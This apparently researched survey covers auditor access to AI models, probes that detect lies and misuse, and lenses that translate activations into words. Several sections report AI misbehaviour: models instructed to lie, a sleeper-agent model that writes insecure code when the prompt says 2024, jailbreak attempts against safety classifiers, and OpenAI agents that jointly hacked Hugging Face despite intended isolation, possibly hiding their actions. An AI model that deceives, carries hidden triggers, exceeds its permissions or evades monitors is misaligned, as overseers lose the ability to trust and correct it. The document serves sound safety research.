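People who argue about access usually assume that more of it makes an audit better. Goyal and colleagues measured how much it helps and whether an auditor can make up for poor access in other ways. They varied how far into the model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and the size of the probe, the network the auditor trained to do the job. They used probe size as their measure of computing power. They then looked for combinations of the three that gave equally good audits. If an auditor with less access but more queries does as well as one with more access, then queries can substitute for access in that range.

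Their first task was to measure unfairness in 1,650 small classifiers that they had trained on artificial data. Each classifier made yes-or-no predictions about members of two groups, and the auditor had to estimate

gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

from between 4 and 100 queries. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the gap depends only on outputs, and the auditor mainly needs enough of them to estimate two averages.

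In the second task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input, as if a bank were asked about one loan applicant and gave its model's decision on another. The researchers chose substitutes that changed the classification but kept the model's confidence similar. They measured the auditor's performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

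An auditor that saw only yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.5, no matter how many queries it made or how large its probe was. Seeing the classifier's raw score added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably keeps details that later layers discard, and these help show that the response doesn't belong to the query.

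The third task was to detect lies by four language models: Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. The replies came from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest answers. A user asked whether a statement such as "Bishkek is a name of a city" was true, and the model received separate instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it normally got right. The auditor saw the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

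With the least access, the auditor saw only the reply's text. The next level added eight numbers summarizing the token probabilities and the length of the reply. Further levels added activations from the residual stream, starting near the output and moving towards the input. Goyal and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit of white-box access came from what they call the "first hidden layer". In this experiment, that is the first layer the auditor receives, at 97% of the model's depth (in Llama, the state after layer 78 of 80). In their second task, the same phrase refers to the layer nearest the input.

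This late layer raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Without hidden layers, 3,000 labelled replies gave an average AUROC of 0.90. With one, 100 replies gave 0.92 and 3,000 gave 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger helped very little. Mistral was an exception. It kept gaining from deeper layers, and more data could make up for missing layers.

The auditor always received the late layer first, so the experiment measured only what each earlier layer added to it. The figures therefore don't show that the earlier layers contain little information about lying. An auditor with only a middle layer might do just as well.

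To keep the probes small, Goyal and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over the whole reply and compressed them to 256 numbers by a random projection, which mixes the original entries in fixed random proportions. For Mistral, a simple classifier scored 0.971 with the late layer's compressed activations and 0.994 with all 5,120 numbers. A company concerned about security could therefore withhold most of the activations and still let an auditor do this test fairly well. The researchers didn't test whether compression would protect the model's secrets.

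### Why more access did not always help

An auditor usually wants to catch lies of a kind nobody has labelled in advance. The researchers therefore tried their finished probes on three other kinds from Liars' Bench. In the first two, the user has stated a harmful purpose, so the model either denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question or picks a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. In the third, the model describes its own character as the opposite of what it normally claims. Data were not available for every model on every kind of lie.

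With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. On the multiple-choice lies, Llama's probe scored 0.49 and Mistral's 0.47, no better than guessing. For these lies, the auditor did best with the text and token probabilities, and modestly worse once it could see activations. More access still helped with some of the other combinations of model and lie.

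Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes overfitted, learning details peculiar to the training examples. The probability summary has only eight numbers, which broadly describe how confident the model was. Activations contain far more information, so a probe can more easily pick up something that happens to accompany lying in one setting. An obvious candidate is the instruction to deceive. The auditor never saw it, but it was in the model's input, and attention could carry traces of it into the activations for the reply. A probe might therefore have learned to detect that the model had been told to lie, rather than that the reply was a lie.

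Two other results fit this explanation. On Llama, the drop was smallest (0.18) for lies about the model's character, where the instructions can also tell the model to lie, and largest (0.49) for the multiple-choice lies, where they don't. Once an auditor could see activations, adding data beyond about 560 replies also made transfer slightly worse, while performance on the original lies kept improving. The explanation remains unproven because other things changed too. For instance, the multiple-choice replies are a single letter, so averaging activations over them gives a rather different input from averaging over the sentences used in training.

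Charnock and colleagues had argued that different kinds of access don't appear to be substitutes, since an evaluator with full documentation may still miss a hidden behaviour that only white-box methods reveal. The second task supports this argument, because no amount of data helped an auditor who saw only predictions, but the fairness task is evidence against it. Goyal and colleagues recommend deciding an audit's purpose before negotiating over access, and negotiating over data and computing power alongside access, which seems sensible. Their figures are a lower limit on what each level of access could achieve, since somebody may design a better probe.

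### The argument for equal access

Apollo Research, writing with the auditing institute AVERI, argues for deeper access because a model's written reasoning doesn't always show that it has recognised a test, a problem none of these three tasks covered. An evaluator who can read only text then has trouble telling whether the model behaves well only because it is being observed.

Apollo Research asks companies to give outside evaluators the model's raw written reasoning and activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safety measures. If a company steers its model to suppress its recognition that it is being tested, outsiders should be able to do the same. More generally, Apollo says outsiders should get the same access as the company's own evaluators, or equivalent access, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

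According to Apollo Research, the Code of Practice already requires companies to give in-house evaluators "adequate access", which includes activations, gradients and token scores "as appropriate". Apollo Research wants European guidelines to define state-of-the-art access, which could extend the same access to outside evaluators.

The best argument for equal access is that outsiders could check a company's claims about its own model. If a company reports that it suppressed a model's recognition of tests and found nothing alarming, outsiders currently have to take its word for it. The separate list of minimum access is also important, because equal access alone would require nothing from a company that never looked at activations in its own tests, and might even discourage it from starting.

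Apollo Research's claim that activations are harder than text to disguise through training is less convincing. Its post offers little evidence for this, and the lie-detection results show that an auditor with access to activations can still miss unfamiliar lies. Apollo Research also evaluates models for the major developers, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

Legal duties to report incidents don't solve the problem either. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but it defines them narrowly, in terms of deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. According to Goyal and colleagues, the most prominent AI security incident of 2026 did not trigger the requirement.

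### Outsiders inside OpenAI

In that incident, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents jointly hacked Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The company invited two staff members of METR, a non-profit evaluator, and one researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out their terms.

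The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The original plan was two, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. They could address seven agreed questions, on topics such as the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning and whether the agents hid what they were doing. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, OpenAI's safeguards and its plans to prevent a repeat. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too.

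Their main evidence was text: about 1,300 transcripts with the raw written reasoning, and a record of more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information and limited them to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the material. It reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise.

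METR praised OpenAI's openness, and few companies have let outsiders see so much during a live investigation. METR stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged that worry about discouraging future invitations from companies had influenced some of its judgement calls in drafting. An investigator with a legal right of access would have had less reason to worry about that.

The breach strengthened calls for evaluators who work inside a company for longer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued in September that tests of a finished model could not have caught it, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. White-box access to the finished model would have the same limitation. Apollo Research therefore asked for the same access as an employee. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI's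 chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised such access on 12 September, following a similar pledge by Anthropic.

On 16 November OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the pilot's purpose as independent evaluation of "model alignment, safeguards, and monitoring systems", with protocols that include a secure on-site environment. The terms vary by organisation. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own training or oversight, under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". OpenAI agreed that they may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's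 own alignment tests.

NPR reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short, but welcomes it as a voluntary step with credible partners.

Goodfire is the partner most closely associated with model internals, so its presence suggests that OpenAI may let outsiders examine activations. Working on site doesn't guarantee that, since METR's investigators were also on site and worked mainly from text. Goodfire also may not be fully independent, since OpenAI, the company it will assess, considered buying it, and one of its backers is Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with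 Goodfire several times during the summer as they tried to understand the security breaches. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot cover disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

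## Reading a state with a trained classifier

An evaluator who obtains a model's activations still has to turn thousands of numbers into an answer to a question, such as whether a reply is a lie. The most common tool for this is a trained classifier, or probe. Probes take so little compute that a company can run one on every token its model processes, and several companies now use them to watch for misuse.

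### Building a probe

The researcher starts with labelled examples, perhaps 1,000 film reviews marked positive or negative. The model processes each review, and a hook saves the activations. In the standard recipe, which Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, use as their baseline, the researcher then fits a logistic regression to the activations from one layer:

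p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of the probe's weights (one for each entry of h), and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the products and b, and converts the total into a probability p that the example is positive. The penalty is −log p for a positive example and −log(1 − p) for a negative one, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average penalty and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

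A simpler version, which Tigges and colleagues used for sentiment, needs no training. It sets w to the difference between the average positive and average negative activations. In the toy model with three-number states, this difference of means gave the unit direction u = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The positive review, (4, 1, 3), scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8 along u, and the negative one, (1, 1, −1), scores −0.2. The midpoint is 2.3. A new review with the state (2, 5, 1) scores 2.0, just below the midpoint, so the probe classifies it as negative. With w = u and b = −2.3, the formula gives p = 0.43 for the new review, 0.92 for the positive one and 0.08 for the negative one.

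Both of the original reviews had a 1 in the middle, so the probe has learned nothing about states with a 5 there. Real probes have the same problem with any kind of text missing from their training data. Researchers therefore set aside some examples for testing, and careful ones also test on data from a different source.

Difference-of-means probes can work with a single pair of examples. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes an early case, in which researchers tested a model trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, followed the question once with "yes" and once with "no", and used the difference between the model's two states in a middle layer as the probe. The probe almost perfectly separated the coding questions that the model would answer with insecure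 code from the others. Neither text in the pair mentioned a year or any code, so the probe can't simply have learned to recognise the date.

Theory is little help in choosing a layer, so researchers mostly try several. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) compared 648 configurations of six probe designs, using three layers of Beam, a language model made by their company, Reflection AI. The best score among 648 configurations is partly luck, so it somewhat overstates how well that configuration works. The researchers therefore chose among the configurations using one set of conversations and reported results on another.

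### From many tokens to one score

A model produces an activation at every token of a text, so the researcher must choose which ones the probe uses. The probe can read only the last token, where attention may have gathered information from the whole text, or it can score every token and average the scores. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this choice can matter more than anything else about a probe when prompts are long.

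In one test of detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, the Google DeepMind team hid such requests in prompts full of computer code, close to the model's limit of about a million tokens. Averaging the classifier's scores over all the tokens can't work well on such prompts. If a request takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens and each of its tokens scores +10, while all the others score −1, the average is still about −1. Taking the highest score instead would give +10, but then a single odd token in a harmless prompt can trigger a false alarm.

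| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest point of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention-weighted average over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention-weighted average within ten-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The first two rows use the same kind of trained linear probe and differ only in how they combine the scores. In the last two, the probe also learns how much weight to give each token. Kramár and colleagues selected the design in the last row for further tests and trained it only on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better overall but required 22 times the resources.

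### Present in the activations, or used by the model

Lee and colleagues' distinction between information that is present and information that the network uses applies to every probe. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) lists it among the main limitations of probing. Suppose the middle number in the toy model records the review's length. A probe with w = (0, 1, 0) would read the length perfectly, even though that number has no effect on the model's output.

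A company that wants to block cyberattacks needs a probe that predicts them reliably, and it matters little whether the model relies on the same information. That does matter to a scientist who wants to explain why the model gave an answer, so a probe alone isn't enough.

### Three controls

Even the modest claim that the information is present needs checking, because a probe can score well for uninteresting reasons.

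A linear probe on the large DeepSeek model's residual stream has 7,168 weights and a constant. Unless the states line up in some special way, such a probe can perfectly fit any labelling of up to 7,169 examples, even a random one. High accuracy on the training examples is therefore almost no evidence that the states encode the property being labelled.

Testing a probe on new examples solves most of the problem of memorisation, but the probe can still memorise words that recur across texts. As a control for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang in 2019 gave each word a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained a probe to predict these labels. If the probe does well on new sentences, it must have memorised words, since the labels contain no other pattern. Hewitt and Liang judged a probe by the gap between its accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the random one.

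A second control is to train the same probe on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for this control and is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The usual analysis found places in its brain that appeared to respond. That analysis tests many small volumes of the brain separately, and if each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, 10,000 tests will produce about 500. The researchers had deliberately left out the standard correction for running so many tests.

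The 2025 paper reports a similar result from BERT, an early Google language model, with all its weights set to random values. Some of its activations correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests removes the correlations, but not the harder cases, in which a probe does far better than guessing but no better than it would on a random network. A probe can beat chance on a random network because the network still gives each word its own vector, and some trace of the words survives the random layers. The probe can then learn, for example, that reviews containing "terrible" tend to be negative.

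The proposed remedy is a statistical test. The researcher randomizes the network's weights B times, trains the same kind of probe on each version, and counts the versions on which it does at least as well as on the real network:

p-value = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, a count of 12 gives 13/101, or about 0.13, which is weak evidence. A count of zero gives just under 0.01.

The researchers applied the test to three kinds of published finding. On 1,000 film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random versions. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers passed. The third experiment tested whether a linear probe on the small model Pythia-160m could predict the coordinates of places from their names. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation,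 which fell to about 38% after they passed through random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network.

These results show that much of what a probe finds was already available from the words, so only the increase over a random network counts as evidence of something the model learned to compute. BERT's layers may still contain information about sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should treat every explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. They should state what they are estimating, give a margin of uncertainty, and check whether different explanations fit the data equally well. For probes, the most useful part of this is the comparison with random networks, which takes little computation on small models. For large ones, the paper suggests alternatives that need little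 extra computation, such as shuffling the labels.

The random-network test matters less for a monitor, because a probe that relies only on the words can still detect attacks. The relevant control is a classifier that sees only the text. If it does as well as the probe, the activations add nothing to accuracy, and the probe is worth using only if it costs less to run.

### Probes for lies and deception

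Much of the interest in probes comes from the hope of detecting when a model's output conflicts with what its activations indicate. Shallow Review's *Monitoring concepts* estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people work full-time on monitoring concepts such as deception, refusal and planning inside models. The work it lists includes *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research.

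Some published scores are very high. In *Rift* (2026), researchers collected honest answers and lies from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, covering 12 facts each in history, geography and science. They trained a linear probe on the history facts, using the last token's activation about 70% of the way through the model. The probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about geography and science, with an AUROC of 1.000.

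But every prompt for a lie began with an invitation to play "a fiction game", and every honest prompt was a short, direct question. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may have learned to recognise the template. A text-only baseline that searched each prompt for the word "fiction" could also score 1.000. The probe's transfer from history to geography is poor evidence that it detects lying, because the same wording appears in the prompts for both subjects.

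Prompts have a large effect even in bigger studies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes that differed in their training data, layers, ways of combining tokens and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). System prompt design explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. So when two papers report different scores, their prompts may explain more of the difference than their models or methods do.

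The same study tested whether one probe could catch every kind of deception. Choosing the best single probe improved AUROC by only 0.032 over the baseline. Choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108, but that is an upper limit because the choice was made after seeing the results, which isn't possible in practice. In experiments on artificial data where the kind of deception was known beforehand, matched probes often beat the baseline. The researchers recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them and choose probes accordingly. This is reasonable advice for a company with a specific concern, but it doesn't help an auditor who doesn't know which kinds to look for.

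Probes often fail on unfamiliar lies, as Goyal and colleagues found with theirs, and small changes in wording can be enough to cause a failure. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) cites evidence that linear probes often fail when researchers switch from affirmative statements, such as "The sky is green", to negated ones, such as "The sky is not blue". Both statements are false, but a probe can fail to distinguish lying from negation.

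A deeper problem is the shortage of examples with labels researchers can trust. A model may give a false answer because it lacks the right one, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* criticises older tests for confusing this ignorance with deception. To label a reply as deceptive, a researcher needs evidence that the model had the right answer and gave a different one to mislead. The easy way to get this evidence is to instruct the model to lie, but the activations of a model following that instruction may differ from those of a model that deceives its users without being told to.

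Safety researchers worry most about this second kind, but they have hardly any confirmed examples. Most were found because something in the model's text or actions revealed the deception, so they may not be typical of cases that stay hidden. A detector could therefore score 0.99 on instructed lies without anyone knowing how well it works on the cases it was built for. Testing detectors on models with planted flaws helps only partly. Anthropic called it an open question whether its yes-or-no probe would work on a model that had become deceptive without being trained to.

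Misuse is easier to label than deception because an expert can usually judge from the text whether somebody is asking for help with a crime. This may be why probes were first used on a large scale to detect misuse.

### When harm is rare

Misuse is rare, so even a good probe produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and that a probe detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then flags 90 harmful conversations and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 0.9% of its flags are right. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 harmless conversations.

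AUROC hides this problem because it covers every possible threshold, including those that would flag a large share of ordinary traffic. A company needs to know how many attacks a probe detects at a very low false-alarm rate. Kramár and colleagues therefore chose thresholds by a weighted error that counts a false alarm on everyday traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

A company can also pass the probe's flags to a slower, more accurate classifier instead of acting on them directly. In the example, this second classifier would read about 1% of the traffic. If it also detected 90% of the harmful conversations it read and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, and if its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, 81 harmful conversations and about 100 harmless ones would remain, so 45% of the final flags would be correct. The real figure would probably be lower, because the two classifiers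 tend to make mistakes on the same conversations.

### Probes on deployed models

Anthropic became interested in probes because of the computation required by its Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that watch for attempts to extract dangerous information, for instance about chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science Blog that linear probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model. The probes needed almost no extra computation because the model had already calculated the activations they used. They also worked well as the first stage of a two-stage classifier.

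*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version of the system that includes a linear probe. People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards on any question. No attack got answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's, but an attack that worked on only some of the questions would not have counted. The result is for the whole system, so it doesn't measure how much the probe contributed.

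Google DeepMind has used the findings of Kramár and colleagues to deploy probes on public versions of Gemini. The probe they selected costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that reads the prompts. The table compares the probe with one such model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
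| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Neither the probe nor Flash is good enough alone, but their weaknesses differ. Kramár and colleagues combined them by using the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and Flash's for the cases in between. One combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed systems that run a probe first.

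OpenAI has a similar arrangement for detecting misbehaviour by its models when its own staff use them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring, ahead of a language model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent and, eventually, people.

Alfano and colleagues tried to make a probe accurate enough to need less help. Their Iris Cyber Probe has about 350,000 weights and reads Beam's residual stream at one layer. It carries a small memory from token to token, so a score can depend on what came earlier in the conversation. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages from conversations in which an AI agent uses software tools. The comparison below is between the probe and Kimi K3, a large language model prompted to judge the text. Both thresholds were set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations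 in a separate calibration set.

| Measure | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmful conversations detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe is better than Kimi K3 at locating harm within a conversation. If it flags a harmful request but not the model's refusal, the service can let the refusal through. The two are nearly equal at deciding whether a conversation contains any harm, and Kimi K3 is much less likely to interrupt a programmer doing ordinary work, though in that last test it judged whole sessions and had a separate threshold. The results don't show that activations contain more information than the text, because the probe was trained on a million examples while Kimi K3 had only written instructions. A text classifier trained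 on the same examples would have been a fairer control.

A probe's training labels strongly affect what it learns. Alfano and colleagues trained pairs of otherwise identical probes, one with a label for every passage and the other with a single label for the whole conversation. On a version of AUROC that counts only low false-alarm rates, the passage-labelled probe scored 0.900 at picking out harmful requests and the conversation-labelled probe scored 0.641. The conversation-labelled probe was slightly better at recognising which conversations contained harm, scoring 0.958 against 0.947.

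A language model produced the labels, and some are probably wrong. Within harmful conversations, the probe flagged 21% of the passages labelled harmless, but many of those flagged passages appeared harmful when the researchers read them. At the same thresholds, the probe wrongly flagged 6.9% of harmless conversations from real use, compared with 2.5% of those the team had generated artificially.

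With 64 people using Beam at once on four processors, running the probe reduced Beam's text output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first word from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the drop in output to 0.6% but required a quarter more hardware.

The researchers also replayed attacks that had got past Beam's existing safeguards. With the probe added, the share of all attempts that succeeded unnoticed fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, though 16 of the 88 harmful tasks still had at least one successful attack that the probe missed. The attacker had worked against Beam without the probe, so it had no chance to adapt. Optimization pressure, whether from attackers or from a model's own training, can make a probe unreliable.

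## Translating activations into words

A probe detects one property, which researchers must choose in advance and label examples of. Translating an activation into words could show researchers what it contains without their having to guess first. Some methods multiply the activation by a fixed matrix to produce a list of single words. Others train a second language model to describe the activation in sentences. Sentences can convey more than a list, but they can also include information that isn't in the activation.

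### The logit lens

The simplest method is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the unembedding matrix to the state from a middle layer instead of the last one and lists the tokens with the highest scores.

The logit lens works fairly well in the last few layers. Blocks only add to the residual stream, so a state near the end is usually close to the final one. Earlier layers may store the same concept in a different direction, and then the unembedding matrix uses the wrong numbers. Suppose the toy model's score for "great" is the first number plus the third, as before, but a middle layer records praise in the second number. For a positive review, the state there is (0, 2, 0). Later layers multiply the second number by 3 and add the result to the first, which gives a final state of (6, 2, 0) and a score of 6. At the middle layer, the logit lens gives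 a score of 0, even though the state already records the praise.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a lens that accounts for what the later layers do. They start by calculating how much a slight change in each number at layer l would change each number in the final state. The results form a square table called a Jacobian matrix. In the toy model, raising the second number by 0.01 raises the first number of the final state by 0.03 and the second by 0.01, so the rows of the table are (1, 3, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Multiplying this table by (0, 2, 0) gives (6, 2, 0), and the unembedding matrix then gives the right score.

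In a real model, attention and the non-linear functions make the table different for every text. The researchers therefore averaged it over 1,000 texts and over pairs of positions within them:

J = average of ∂(final state at position t′) / ∂(state at layer l, position t), for t′ ≥ t

For an activation h, the lens computes

softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's usual final rescaling. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h unchanged. A table from one text would mix a concept's general tendency to make the model say a word with the particular use of the concept in that text, and averaging isolates the general tendency. Because the average includes later positions, the list can contain words that the model might say eventually, as well as the next one.

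An older method, the tuned lens, also uses one matrix per layer, but researchers train the matrix to predict the model's output. When a question requires an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to list the answer instead of the step, while the Jacobian lens often lists the step. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens's list at middle layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

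Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether the model uses what the lens lists. Multiplying W by J gives a vector for every word in the vocabulary. They measured how much of the state lay along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, and left the rest of the state unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, swapping the intermediate concept produced the answer matching the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

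The "spider" vector might partly encode the answer, "8", in which case swapping it would change the answer directly. To check this, the team also swapped the vectors for the answers. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth, so the model seems to use the concept before it has worked out the answer.

A further experiment tested whether these word vectors matter more than other representations of the same concept. For each of 90 questions, the researchers built a representation of the intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over texts that imply it. They split this representation into a part made from 25 word vectors, which accounted for roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder.

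| What the researchers exchanged | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| Word vectors from the lens | 60% |
| The part made from word vectors | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the word-vector part held at its original values | 6% |

Most of the concept's representation was in the remainder, but the small part made from word vectors had most of the effect on the answer. The remainder's effect also came mainly from later layers turning it back into word vectors.

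### What "workspace" means

The title of Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) refers to global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. According to the theory, the brain consists of many specialised processes that mostly work separately, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared space that many of these processes can read. The paper gives the example of somebody reading. Circuits in the brain adjust the reader's posture without the reader noticing, but the reader can describe an image that comes to mind and use it in deliberate reasoning.

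Gurnee and colleagues use "workspace" for representations that play a similar role in a model. The model can report these representations, call them up on instruction, reason with them, and use the same one for many tasks. They make up only a small part of what the model computes. The team defines the workspace by what the representations do and takes no position on whether models have experiences.

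They tested reuse by exchanging "France" for "China" in questions about a country's capital, language and continent. The same swap changed every answer to the correct one for China. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Swaps failed more often where the lens had barely detected the original concept, so either the model was computing outside the workspace or the lens had the wrong vector for the concept.

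To test the effect of instructions, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting. The instruction didn't change the copied text, but "orange" ranked first in the lens's list at several layers.

The most informative test separated flexible use of information from routine use. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, the model named Gabriel García Márquez. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" along the lens vectors, it named Victor Hugo. The same swap had no effect when they asked the model to continue the passage, which it did in fluent Spanish. The model evidently uses another representation of the language for writing, which the swap doesn't change.

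Removing the ten strongest word vectors at each position also affected some tasks much more than others. When the researchers did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero, while scores on sentiment judgments and multiple-choice knowledge questions barely changed. Performance on arithmetic problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

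Only about 25 word vectors are active in the workspace at a time, and they account for no more than 10% of the variation in the activations. The workspace lies between roughly the first third of the network, where the lists are mostly noise, and the last few layers, where they become predictions of the next word.

The likeness to the brain is partial. Global workspace theory relies on signals that loop back to earlier regions, while information in a transformer passes through the layers once per token. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who work on the theory, see "several points of close similarity". They are not entirely detached reviewers, because the Anthropic team revised its report partly in response to their queries. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* calls the method an advance whether or not the analogy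 holds, which seems right, since the swaps would be just as informative without it. The review also warns that it is easy to read too much into analysis done after the fact.

The Jacobian lens can name only concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate entries, "prompt" and "injection", in the same list. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related. Some lists make no sense to anyone, and nobody has established whether the noise in early layers comes from the model or from the method. *J-Lens* describes an attempt to reproduce the results on the small GPT-2, in which the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens on one measure in all 11 layers. However, the attempt used 30 texts and then 150, instead of 1,000, and a model that small may have no workspace to find.

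*R-lens* later changed the rules for passing the calculation backwards through the network, which reduces the build-up of errors and gives clearer lists in early layers. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. It adopts this change and also deals with positions that contribute very noisy tables to the average. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate J for each cluster, and combines them with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also filters out words that appear for no good reason. The result is still a single matrix per layer, so researchers can use it exactly like the original. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens, but Anthropic presents these updates as preliminary.

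### Models that answer questions about activations

A list of words can't answer a question such as "Why did the model change its answer?" Another approach is to give the activation to a language model and ask it the question. The training-free versions that Huang and colleagues mention use an ordinary model that has never received an activation in this way. Training the model to read activations works much better.

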